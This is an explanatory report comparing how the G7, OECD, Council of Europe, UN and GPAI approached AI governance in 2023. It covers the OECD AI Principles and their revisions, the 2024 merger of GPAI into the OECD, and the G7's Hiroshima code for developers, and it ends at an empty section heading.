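# The G7, OECD, Council of Europe, UN and Global Partnership on AI: international AI governance in 2023 compared

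## Why did five international bodies take up AI in 2023?

International AI governance is the attempt by states, with some companies and civil society groups, to manage artificial intelligence across borders without a world government. In 2023 five international bodies were writing or promoting international rules for AI: the Group of Seven (G7), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe, the United Nations (UN) and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Most had worked on AI for years. The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 made that work urgent and turned much of it towards generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

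### The five bodies

The G7 is a club of leaders. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part (International Institute for Sustainable Development, *G7 Leaders Recommit to Achieve SDGs by 2030, Net Zero by 2050*). The presidency rotates each year (Germany in 2022, Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024). The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent staff, so its statements carry only political weight.

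The OECD is a policy organisation. Its 38 member countries, in the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, send ambassadors to a governing Council, according to the OECD's *Members and partners*. The staff collect data, compare national policies and help governments draft common standards, of which the OECD counts more than 450. Any country that accepts an OECD Recommendation is called an "adherent", whether or not it is a member.

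The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that works largely through treaties. It was founded in 1949, is based in Strasbourg and has 46 European member countries. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, on which the European Court of Human Rights gives binding judgments. Governments negotiate minimum legal standards at the Council, each state decides which to join, and the organisation monitors how well they comply.

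Of the five bodies, only the UN has near-universal membership, with 193 member states. Its work on AI in 2023 was spread across several bodies. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, and the Human Rights Council and the International Telecommunication Union each had their own projects. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres added the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body), a group of experts, to recommend how the world should govern the technology.

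GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay", was a partnership of governments and experts. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in June 2020, and in their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) they tied it to the values of the OECD's Recommendation on AI. People from universities, companies and civil society worked in it alongside officials, on research and practical projects; GPAI described its aim as closing the gap between theory and practice. (In European legislation the same letters often abbreviate "general-purpose AI", which has nothing to do with the partnership.)

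### Soft law and treaties

Nearly everything these bodies issued on AI in 2023 was soft law, meaning principles, recommendations or codes that governments agree on and expect states or companies to follow, without any legal duty to do so. The OECD can issue Decisions that bind its members, but its Recommendations are not binding. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation for lawyers, describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that adherents are expected to try to put into practice.

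The value of that expectation is disputed. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) express doubt in *Global AI governance*. Their best evidence is that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted its 2021 Recommendation, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to implement the policy tools it proposed, and the others suffered no consequences. Vague wording is another problem. Every member of the G20, a larger group of major economies, supports fairness in AI, but the European Union and China draw opposite conclusions from that principle about facial recognition.

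However, a voluntary code may be the only practical guidance a company has during the years legislators need to pass a law and the further time regulators need to enforce it. Some voluntary texts later become binding, for example when a legislature writes a technical standard into law.

A treaty creates legal duties in steps. The Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms explains the three relevant here: signature, ratification and entry into force. A state signs to express its intention to join. The treaty does not yet bind it, but the state must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. When the state ratifies, it gives its definitive consent and must from then on respect and implement the treaty. The treaty enters into force, or takes legal effect, once enough states have consented. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home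 and pass whatever laws the treaty needs, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*.

The households in a block of flats face the same choices. A notice in the stairwell asking for quiet after ten o'clock is soft law, because neighbours expect one another to comply but nobody can sue over it. A contract for a new lift is more like a treaty. Several residents put their names down at a meeting to show that they intend to join (signature), then consult their families and check their savings before committing themselves (ratification). The contract takes effect once five households have committed (entry into force), and only households that have committed have to pay.

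At the end of 2023, none of the five bodies had a binding text on AI in force. The Council of Europe was negotiating one, a treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used (the Framework Convention), which opened for signature in 2024.

### The Council of Europe is not the European Union

People confuse the Council of Europe with the European Union (EU) often enough that the Council of Europe keeps a web page, *Do not get confused*, to explain the difference. The EU has 27 member states and the Council of Europe has 46. The EU has a parliament that makes law and its own court in Luxembourg. Its members' heads of state and government meet as the European Council, which is easily confused with the Council of Europe. Every EU member state also belongs to the Council of Europe, and the two organisations cooperate closely, but the Council of Europe describes them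 as separate entities with different roles. The EU can also sign some Council of Europe treaties in its own right.

The EU takes part in the G7 and in the OECD's work, was a founding member of GPAI, and could join the AI treaty. It is not one of the five bodies compared here because its main instrument, the AI Act, is binding legislation for its own territory. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict rules for others that carry serious risk. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 and it became law in 2024. During 2023 it was still a draft, but negotiators elsewhere had to take it into account.

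### What ChatGPT changed

The five bodies were already working on AI before 2023. UN member states had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), ministers traced the work from a G7 discussion of AI principles in 2016, through the OECD AI Principles of 2019, to the founding of GPAI in 2020, an account that reflects well on the G7. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) starts instead with a forum the OECD held in 2016, and gives most of the credit to a group of more than 50 experts. In both accounts, the network was in place more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

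A few months of public alarm followed ChatGPT's release, as the journalist Bertuzzi described in mid-2023 in *The latest dimension of the global race for an AI governance framework*. Some business leaders and technologists called for a six-month pause on powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others signed another statement, which ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both appeals met some scepticism, partly because several signatories were building the technology themselves, and partly because talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that AI could already do. During the same period, Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT for a few weeks, and in April China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI.

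The pressure rose quickly, judging by the wording of two G7 texts. At the end of April the G7's digital ministers saw a need to take stock of generative AI "in the near term". Three weeks later the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima, in the same week that Altman asked a US Senate panel for new rules. In their communiqué, reproduced in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), the leaders saw a need to do so "immediately". They told their ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI Process, and to hold its discussions by the end of the year. The possible topics they listed included copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation.

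The work went to existing bodies even though Guterres, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak and Altman all argued for a new international AI institution. They wanted it modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Roberts and colleagues think that such plans fit badly with geopolitical reality. States regard AI as a source of economic and military advantage, the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, and even the members of the G7 disagreed about which instruments to use. A new agency would have needed agreement among governments that did not trust one another, whereas the OECD could start on a report with its existing staff and the G7 already had its next meeting scheduled.

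Timing also mattered. Bertuzzi reported that the AI Act might not take effect for a couple of years. At the end of May, Margrethe Vestager, a member of the European Commission, proposed a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI at a meeting between the EU and the United States. The code was to build on the Hiroshima AI Process.

### The year 2023, by date

- **29–30 April:** G7 digital ministers meet in Takasaki, Japan, and plan further talks on generative AI.
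- **19–21 May:** G7 leaders meet in Hiroshima and launch the Hiroshima AI Process.
- **18 July:** The UN Security Council holds its first meeting devoted to AI.
- **7 September:** Ministers endorse an OECD report on generative AI in the G7's *Digital & Tech Ministers' Statement* (2023).
- **26 October:** The UN technology envoy announces the 39 members of the UN Advisory Body.
- **30 October:** Leaders welcome guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers (the Hiroshima code) in the G7's *Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023).
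- **1–2 November:** The United Kingdom hosts an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **8 November:** The OECD Council revises the definition of an "AI system" in its Recommendation.
- **1 December:** G7 ministers endorse a Comprehensive Policy Framework, which collects the year's Hiroshima texts.
- **6 December:** G7 leaders urge AI developers and users to support those texts, as Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records.
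- **18 December:** The Council of Europe's Committee on AI issues a draft of the Framework Convention.

The G7 finished its code a little over five months after the leaders' instruction. In the G7's December ministers' statement (2023), ministers took this as proof that "democracies can act quickly". The speed was possible partly because the code was voluntary, so no parliament had to approve it and no company faced a penalty for ignoring it. The Council of Europe's negotiators, who were drafting legal duties, still had months of work ahead of them in December, with ratification to follow. Roberts and colleagues point out that states have historically been slow to ratify the organisation's conventions, which is a problem when AI changes so fast.

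### More than fifty initiatives, and why these five

The day after the G7 leaders issued their code, Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, published a survey of the field. *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023) counted more than 50 active international initiatives on AI governance, with almost as many forums or organisations behind them. Nearly a quarter came from within the UN system. Only the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU's AI Act aimed at binding rules across borders. Most of the rest produced voluntary guidance, principles, reports or events. The UN Advisory Body was the only one explicitly seeking to establish a new UN institution.

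Because the total gives a treaty negotiation and a series of conferences the same weight, it does little to show which initiatives mattered. It is good evidence that the field was crowded and that binding rules were rare.

The five stand out from the other initiatives because their members are governments and they dealt with AI in general, whereas many others kept to a single field such as health or weapons. Together they also cover most of the forms that international rules can take, from a leaders' statement to a treaty. Several of them relied on one another. The OECD provided GPAI's secretariat, and the G7 leaders named both as partners in the Hiroshima AI Process. The Council of Europe is included because it was the only one of the five negotiating a treaty on AI, and the UN because it is the only one in which every country has a seat.

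Comparing these five bodies leaves out other efforts. Industry wholly or partly created the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, and the international standards bodies write technical specifications that companies may adopt. China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and BRICS, which then consisted of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, planned a joint study group on AI, but neither had yet produced rules to compare with those of the five bodies.

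Global Partners Digital expected some of the fifty to consolidate as money and attention ran short. GPAI merged with the OECD the following year.

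## What do the OECD AI Principles require?

The OECD AI Principles are ten short statements on how to build, use and govern artificial intelligence. Five concern AI systems and the people responsible for them, and the other five are recommendations to governments. They form the core of the Recommendation that the OECD Council adopted on 22 May 2019, which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation is not legally binding, and almost every sentence of the principles uses the word "should", but some of the principles are fairly specific.

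### The five principles for AI

The principles are mainly for "AI actors", the OECD's term for organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life, from design to operation.

"Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" is the broadest of the five principles. Everyone involved should aim for AI that benefits people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality or protecting nature. This is closer to a statement of purpose than a rule, and it would be hard to clearly breach. Governments have mostly responded with support programmes. Examples in the OECD's (2024) report to its Council on how countries had implemented the Recommendation include a French scheme that helps small firms adopt AI and Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing.

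Under the principle of "human-centred values and fairness", AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. They should also build in safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", which means roughly that a person can still decide. In the Netherlands, public authorities that use algorithms must now assess the effect on fundamental rights.

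Under the "transparency and explainability" principle, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work. Anyone the system affects should be able to understand the outcome, and anyone it harms should be able to challenge it. If screening software rejects a job applicant, for example, the employer should tell her that software was involved and explain the factors behind the result in plain language so that she can contest it. Helsinki and Amsterdam apply the same idea to local government by keeping public registers of the algorithms they use.

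"Robustness, security and safety" means that a system should work properly in normal use and under "foreseeable use or misuse", without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". To achieve this, the 2019 text called for traceability, which means keeping records of data, processes and decisions so that somebody can later work out why the system produced a given result. It also called for risk management at every phase of the system's life. Canada has made part of this mandatory for its federal institutions, which must complete and publish an impact assessment before launching an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions.

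The accountability principle was a single sentence in 2019, under which AI actors should answer for whether their systems work properly and for respecting the other four principles, according to their roles.

Four of the five principles contain the phrase "consistent with the state of art", and each of the four also makes what is required depend on the context. This flexibility lets the same sentence cover both a hospital scanner and a film recommendation service. It also lets a developer who has left out a safeguard easily argue that the safeguard was not appropriate in that case.

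### The five recommendations to governments

The recommendations to governments are closer to industrial policy than to regulation. Governments should:

- invest in AI research and in open datasets
- foster the infrastructure and data that AI needs, and ways to share them safely
- help new systems move from research to use, including through controlled testing
- train workers and support those who lose their jobs
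- cooperate across borders on technical standards and comparable statistics.

Under the OECD AI Principles, governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate," their existing rules, with the stated purpose of encouraging innovation and competition in trustworthy AI. The Principles do not call for new AI laws.

France put €445 million into its national AI research programme between 2018 and 2022. In 2020, Norway's data protection authority opened a regulatory sandbox, where firms can test new products with the regulator. Governments did less about employment. They reported more than 200 policies on skills and the labour market, mostly education and training, but the OECD found that few governments were monitoring AI's effect on jobs.

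### How an OECD Recommendation works

OECD members develop standards by consensus. A member that does not intend to carry out a Recommendation usually abstains when the Council adopts it, although it has no legal duty to abstain. This custom gives adherence some meaning, because a government that did not intend to comply could have abstained. In 2020 the OECD wrote that Recommendations have "great moral force" and that adherents should do their "utmost" to implement them in full. The OECD now uses slightly milder wording, writing that adherents "will do their best".

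The only formal check is reporting. In 2019 the OECD Council told its digital policy committee to report on implementation within five years. In April 2024 the committee reported progress on all ten principles, relying largely on evidence from the governments themselves. National officials report their AI policies to the OECD twice a year, and the committee's delegates also received a questionnaire in December 2023. Only seventeen respondents answered its question about the opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered the one about risks.

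A list of policies also doesn't show what the principles changed. One of the report's examples of transparency is a French law from 2016, three years before the Recommendation existed. The next report is due by May 2029, and after that the committee must report at least every ten years. That is a long interval for a technology that has changed so much in the past two years.

The Principles started with 42 adherents (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). At the end of 2023 there were 46: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. China and India were not among them.

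The current number of adherents is slightly uncertain. The OECD's overview page gives 47, the same total as in 2024, when the OECD included the European Union in its count. But Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counted ten adherents from outside the OECD, which would make 48. Most likely, the OECD has not updated its page. Adherence is now also a condition for joining GPAI, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

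### What counts as an AI system

The Recommendation defines an "AI system" to establish which software it covers. This definition was the only part that the OECD changed in 2023. The committee approved new wording on 16 October and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

| 2019 wording | November 2023 wording | Purpose of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | To make clear that nobody need have spelled out the objectives |
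| No mention of input | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | To stress the role of input, which can come from people or machines |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | To make clear that generative AI is covered |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | To be clearer and match other international texts |
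| "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | To reflect that some systems go on changing once in use |

Adding "content" closed the most obvious gap in the 2019 definition. A chatbot that writes an essay is not making a recommendation or a decision in the ordinary sense, so a company could have argued that the definition did not cover it. Dropping "human-defined" also matters because a model that learns from large amounts of data can acquire objectives that no programmer wrote down.

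The definition remains very broad. It has no threshold for computing power or ability, so it covers a simple spam filter as well as the most capable model. A lawmaker who wants stricter rules for advanced systems has to add a threshold. Even so, the negotiators of both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty adopted the new definition.

### The revision of May 2024

The principles themselves kept their 2019 wording until 3 May 2024, when ministers adopted a wider revision, much of it in response to generative AI.

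Several changes concerned false content and misuse. The principle on values and fairness now includes "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI", together with respect for freedom of expression. AI actors should also guard against "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". The OECD reasoned that people can use an adaptable system for tasks its designers never planned, including cyber-attacks. "Human determination" became "human agency and oversight", and the principle's heading now mentions human rights and privacy, which previously appeared only in the text below it.

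For advanced AI, the most important addition is in the safety principle. It calls for mechanisms to ensure that a system can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely" if it risks causing undue harm or starts to "exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD's report connected this clause to the "risk of humans losing control over AI systems", a key topic at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier. However, the mechanisms need only be in place "as appropriate", and the clause does not make developers, operators or anyone else responsible for providing them.

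The transparency principle became more detailed but in one respect weaker. AI actors should now explain a system's "capabilities and limitations" and the sources of its data. But they owe affected people a plain explanation only "where feasible and useful", a condition absent in 2019. The rejected job applicant can still expect information that helps her challenge the result, but the employer has more room to argue about how much to provide.

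The OECD moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle because it had concluded that they apply to all the principles. The risks to manage now include violations of labour rights and of intellectual property rights, which had become a much greater concern with generative AI. The OECD also changed "bias" to "harmful bias", to single out the kind that leads to unfairness or discrimination. AI actors should also follow "responsible business conduct", which can mean working with suppliers and users to reduce risks.

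Smaller additions included environmental sustainability, open-source tools, social protection for displaced workers and "interoperable" governance, meaning that national rules may differ as long as they work together.

### Classification, incidents and the policy database

Ministers can do little with a principle such as robustness unless somebody works out how to apply it. By 2023 the OECD had several projects for this purpose, most of them on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website it opened in February 2020.

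The classification framework, published in February 2022, gives officials a common way to describe an AI system before they judge its risks. A translation program and a program that detects disease might use similar techniques, but their mistakes have very different consequences, so an assessment has to consider where and how people use the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used the framework in its guidance on AI risk.

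Incident tracking was still at an early stage. An "AI incident" is, broadly, an event in which an AI system causes harm, such as discrimination or a breach of privacy. In *Approaches to AI Regulation and Global Governance*, Wyckoff (2023), who headed the OECD's directorate for science, technology and innovation, presented data in July 2023 from a monitor that the OECD had not yet released, and concluded that a growing number of AI systems were causing harm. However, the monitor collected its cases from news reports, and the number of reports also depends on journalists' interest in AI, which was very high after the release of ChatGPT. The OECD started with the press because organisations do not disclose many incidents publicly. An expert group was working on a definition and a reporting framework, and the OECD has since published proposed definitions and a common framework that countries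 can adapt to their own laws.

The policy database was the most developed of the three. In January 2024 it held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, of which adherents and the European Union had contributed 850. Forty-one of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy. The OECD now describes the database as covering more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Officials can use it to see how other countries have handled a problem, but because governments describe their own policies, it is less reliable on whether those policies worked than on what was announced.

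### Are the principles too vague?

Roberts and colleagues object that high-level principles "accommodate different ideological positions". They give the example of facial recognition, writing that applying the principle of fairness in the EU involves banning the technology, while the authorities in China permit systems that recognise people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability. If both policies are compatible with fairness, agreeing to the principle rules out very little.

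The contrast in this example is less stark than it sounds, because the AI Act bans only certain uses of facial recognition. China has also never adhered to the OECD Recommendation, but it supported the G20 AI Principles, which the G20 drew from the OECD's text in June 2019.

The OECD's wording is also more definite than the single word "fairness", because the same principle includes non-discrimination and equality. Software that sorts people by ethnicity is difficult to reconcile with either. The deeper problem is that the Recommendation has no court or complaints procedure, so each government interprets the principle for itself, and more precise wording alone would not change that.

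Some of the governments that had adhered to the principles made a similar complaint, answering the OECD's questionnaire that the main obstacle was turning such general principles into practical measures. Several thought the principles would not be enough to control AI's risks without regulation, and one wanted more work on whether they were effective for the most advanced systems. These criticisms are harder to dismiss than those of outside scholars because they come from the principles' own supporters and appear in an otherwise favourable report.

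The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the 2024 revision, defends this flexibility. Countries have different laws, cultures and resources, it argues, and a non-binding text lets each adapt the principles at a manageable pace. The argument is convincing as an explanation of how so many governments came to agree. The G20 took up the principles within weeks, and it is hard to imagine China and the United States accepting a text with a specific rule on facial recognition.

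Defenders of the principles can add that more precise rules and guidance came later. According to the OECD, countries have begun writing the principles into binding law. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on them for their national strategies, and the United Kingdom based its principles for regulators on them. After the 2024 revision, the OECD published more detailed advice for companies in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*.

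It is difficult to tell how much of this would have happened without the Recommendation. The European Union, for example, had its own reasons to legislate. The definition of an AI system, which lawmakers borrowed most directly, is also the most exact passage in the Recommendation. This counts against the idea that the text was useful because it was vague.

Politicians still treat the principles as a reference point. In September 2026, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly adopted a draft resolution inviting governments to align their AI strategies and regulations with the OECD Principles and the Council of Europe's treaty (Karamanli, 2026, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*).

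## Why did the Global Partnership on AI merge with the OECD?

GPAI merged with the OECD in July 2024 because the agreement for the OECD to host GPAI's secretariat was expiring, and GPAI's members had failed to negotiate a new one. They had also disagreed from the start about what GPAI was for. Canada and France wanted a scientific panel that would guide AI policy around the world, but the United States would only join something more modest.

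### From climate panel to partnership

On 7 June 2018, shortly before Canada hosted that year's G7 summit, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). In the proposed mandate, the Prime Minister of Canada described the panel as a "global point of reference" for AI research that would write assessments at its members' request and help to "guide AI policy development". *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reported that the panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Under the draft structure in IPAI's *Organizational fact sheet*, on a French government website, participating countries would commit to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions.

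France, which held the G7 presidency, presented the plan for the partnership to the leaders at Biarritz in August 2019. Every member supported it except the United States, where the Trump administration thought that too much attention to regulation would hold back American companies. The United States joined in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, wanted democracies to counter China's influence over standards for facial recognition and surveillance. He also told the Associated Press that the group's scope had changed during a year of negotiations, in which American officials had insisted that it would not set standards or make policy (*US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, Inquirer Technology, 2020).

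Andrew Wyckoff, the former head of the OECD directorate responsible for AI, described two further American requests in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). Washington wanted the OECD to host the new body, and it wanted the OECD AI Principles as its foundation. Wyckoff also attributes the change of name to the United States, because the administration disliked any association with the IPCC and climate change. That is plausible, although the panel had already become the Global Partnership on AI by early January 2020, almost five months before the United States joined, so the change must have been an early concession. (His article dates the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 a year too early.)

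G7 technology ministers launched GPAI on 28 May 2020, and its fifteen founding members issued their joint statement on 15 June. The American conditions alone did not rule out the original idea of a body like the IPCC, which doesn't make policy either. GPAI's rules kept a sentence about assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information that closely follows the IPCC's mandate. But the experts were to spend most of their time on separate practical projects rather than one authoritative review of the evidence. The UN later took up the idea of such a review with its own scientific panel.

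### How a project moved through GPAI

GPAI had a governmental half and an expert half. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), which were in force in 2023, the governments met in two councils. Ministers from every member met once a year as the Ministerial Council, which had the final say, admitted new members and approved themes for the experts' work. Officials from the same governments met about three times a year as the Executive Council, which approved projects and budgets. If a member objected to a decision, either council could settle it by a two-thirds vote.

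The roughly 150 experts served as individuals for three-year terms and received no fee. They did most of their work in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. A Steering Committee of six government representatives and six experts connected the governments with the experts.

Suppose experts on the future of work wanted to study software that sets employees' shifts. Their working group would propose the project to the Steering Committee, which would add it to a draft work plan and send the plan to the Executive Council. If the governments approved, at least three experts would lead the study and sign off its report. The full body of experts would review the report before it reached the ministers. The ministers could welcome it or issue recommendations based on it, but no government had to act on the findings.

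The working groups relied on "expert support centres", which national governments paid for. CEIMIA, the centre in Montreal, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, according to its *Activity Report* (2025). A centre at Inria, France's national research institute for digital technology, supported the group on the future of work, and Japan later added a centre in Tokyo.

The OECD had a small role in GPAI. Its secretariat for GPAI organised the governments' meetings and kept the records, but had to stay out of the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. Every GPAI publication had to carry a notice that GPAI was separate from the OECD. Meanwhile, the OECD had its own AI staff, working party of governments and network of experts, all dealing with similar subjects.

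### What GPAI produced

GPAI's rules required it to concentrate on applying AI and putting the OECD's principles into practice, rather than on writing high-level norms, and barred it from work on national defence. Its output was therefore mainly reports, datasets and tools. *Climate Change and AI*, published in 2021, advised governments on using AI against climate change and on limiting AI's own emissions.

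Another project came much closer to policy. In 2023, experts from the responsible AI group argued that developers should not release a foundation model, the large general type of model behind chatbots, unless they also supplied a reliable way to detect the content it generates. The proposal was relevant to the most advanced systems of the time, but only a law or a regulator could enforce it, and GPAI had no power to turn it into a rule.

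GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 13 December 2023, as Japan was about to hand the chair to India. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they made sustainable agriculture a new priority and supported India's plan to widen access to computing power, data and other resources for AI research. They also wanted more low- and middle-income countries to join. They listed risks such as disinformation, unemployment and threats to human rights, but their response to generative AI was to offer more applied projects.

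The Indian minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar described the outcome more grandly, telling reporters that GPAI would be "in the front and centre of shaping the future of governance", according to Deccan Herald's *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* (2023). The declaration gave GPAI no new powers or money to do this.

The ministers also promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". By then its hosting agreement had less than three weeks left.

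### What went wrong?

Wyckoff attributes GPAI's difficulties to control by its two founders, unstable funding and a disputed mission. In his account, Canada and France had wanted an independent institution that they led, and they accepted the OECD's help mainly for convenience. Their centres in Montreal and Paris organised all the substantive work. Other governments had no clear way to contribute and came to feel that GPAI did not belong to them.

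Under the terms of reference, Canada and France each had one vote, like every other member, and projects needed the approval of a council on which all the governments sat. But the centres had a good deal of practical influence because they ran the election of the experts' chair, handled money for projects and hired outside contractors. Members without a centre could more easily approve or reject a project than help run it.

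Wyckoff's argument about funding is stronger. He argues that governments find it almost impossible to fund another government's research centre, and GPAI had attracted members by suggesting that they would pay little or nothing. The secretariat depended on voluntary contributions, and its staff changed often. He estimates that a new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Before the merger, each member was expected to contribute €54,000 to GPAI's secretariat. If all 29 members had paid in full, the total would have been less than €1.6 million, although Canada, France and Japan paid for their centres separately.

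The dispute over GPAI's mission was probably the hardest to resolve. Many experts had joined expecting to advise on policy, as the 2018 mandate implied. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI should supply practical tools. Wyckoff thinks this frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful results, while the OECD produced its definition of AI, its classification framework and its work on incidents. A clearer mandate would have helped, but the United States had joined because of the limit on policy work. Canada and France could not have restored their original plan without risking the loss of the country with the most important AI companies.

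Wyckoff is hardly a neutral source, since he used to work for the OECD, which he recommends as the solution. He does credit Canada and France with nearly doubling GPAI's membership in four years, which he calls its clearest success.

The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, gives a more positive account. Its *Rapport d'activités 2024-2025* (2025) calls the move into the new partnership a considerable challenge that the centre handled very successfully, and takes the result as a sign of other parties' confidence in its work. CEIMIA depends on government support, which gives it a reason to be positive. *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024), a news article in Science|Business, puts more weight on geopolitics. It describes GPAI as a "hyper-ambitious attempt" at global consensus that had weak support from the United States and little involvement from China. Better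 administration would not have solved either problem.

### The terms of the merger

The immediate cause of the merger was that GPAI needed a new hosting agreement for its secretariat, according to the approved concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024). The OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a replacement failed that year, so members extended the agreement to 30 June 2024 and asked a small working group to find a lasting solution.

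The group offered GPAI's members two options in March. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The members chose the joint body and worked out the details over the next few months. Late changes clarified the role of the expert centres, the equal standing of members and control of the budget, which suggests these were the sensitive points. Ministers had until 28 June to object in writing, two days before the hosting arrangement expired. They announced the merger in New Delhi on 3–4 July.

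The new partnership began with 44 countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a new member | Ministers could decide by a two-thirds vote | Every existing member must accept the decision |
| Experts' place in steering the work | Six of the twelve votes on the Steering Committee | Seats on a Steering Group that prepares decisions but takes none |
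| Annual contribution | €54,000 per member | €20,000 for countries outside the OECD; OECD members pay through the OECD's budget |
| Secretariat | Separate from the OECD's AI staff, though in the same organisation | Combined with the OECD's AI work |

The concept note's central promise is "equal footing". India, which does not belong to the OECD, has the same say as France over new members and the programme of work. This equality is limited, because the partnership works under OECD rules and its budget is part of the overall OECD budget, which only OECD members adopt.

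Consensus protects small members from being outvoted, but it also gives each country a veto over applicants. Science|Business raised this issue when OECD officials would not comment on whether China might join. The requirement to adhere to the OECD Recommendation is also stricter than the old rules, which let a country such as India endorse a copy of the principles instead.

The experts gained more direct access to the officials who write OECD policy, but they lost their votes. A new Plenary of governments now approves the work, and experts, companies, trade unions and civil society attend as observers. The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo kept their national funding and received seats on the Steering Group. They can also run projects outside the official programme, under a related brand, after giving member governments three weeks to comment.

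OECD official Audrey Plonk called the merger "a way to reinforce" work on AI policy and said it gave the effort an institutional home. Science|Business concluded that it turned GPAI into "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which countries outside the organisation could influence policy decisions. The two descriptions are compatible, because GPAI kept its name and gained steadier funding but gave up most of the independence that its ministers had promised to strengthen seven months earlier.

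### GPAI in 2026

According to the OECD, GPAI's members are now 46 countries and the European Union, and it has more than 500 experts. Its ministers met in New Delhi again on 20 February 2026, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs, and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members.

In their summary of that meeting, the co-chairs of GPAI (2026) listed its main projects, which include tracking national AI policies, collecting data on computing capacity and investment, studying AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and examining AI in agriculture. GPAI also supports the voluntary reporting scheme for companies that follow the Hiroshima code, which gives it a modest role in overseeing advanced AI. Another project, the AI Policy Toolkit, is now available on the OECD's AI website and helps governments compare their policies with those of other countries and identify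 priorities.

The OECD was already doing much of this work before 2024, so it is difficult to say what GPAI adds beyond a wider membership and the three centres. That membership has grown slowly. Plonk said in 2024 that Africa was a focus for recruitment and that lower costs would help developing countries to join, but the two countries that have joined since are both wealthy, and Senegal is still the only African member.

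## What did the G7 ask of AI developers?

The G7 asked companies that build the most advanced AI systems to test them before release, watch for misuse afterwards, guard them against theft, publish their capabilities and limits, and label the content they generate. These requests come from the Hiroshima code, a voluntary list of eleven actions that G7 leaders welcomed on 30 October 2023. Neither GPAI nor the OECD had given the leading developers much detailed guidance, because GPAI's governments had limited it to practical projects and the OECD's principles cover every kind of AI. For more than a year, the G7 had no system for checking whether companies followed the code. Since April 2025, the OECD has published reports that companies write about themselves, and by May 2026 it had 25.

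### From the April meeting to the December framework

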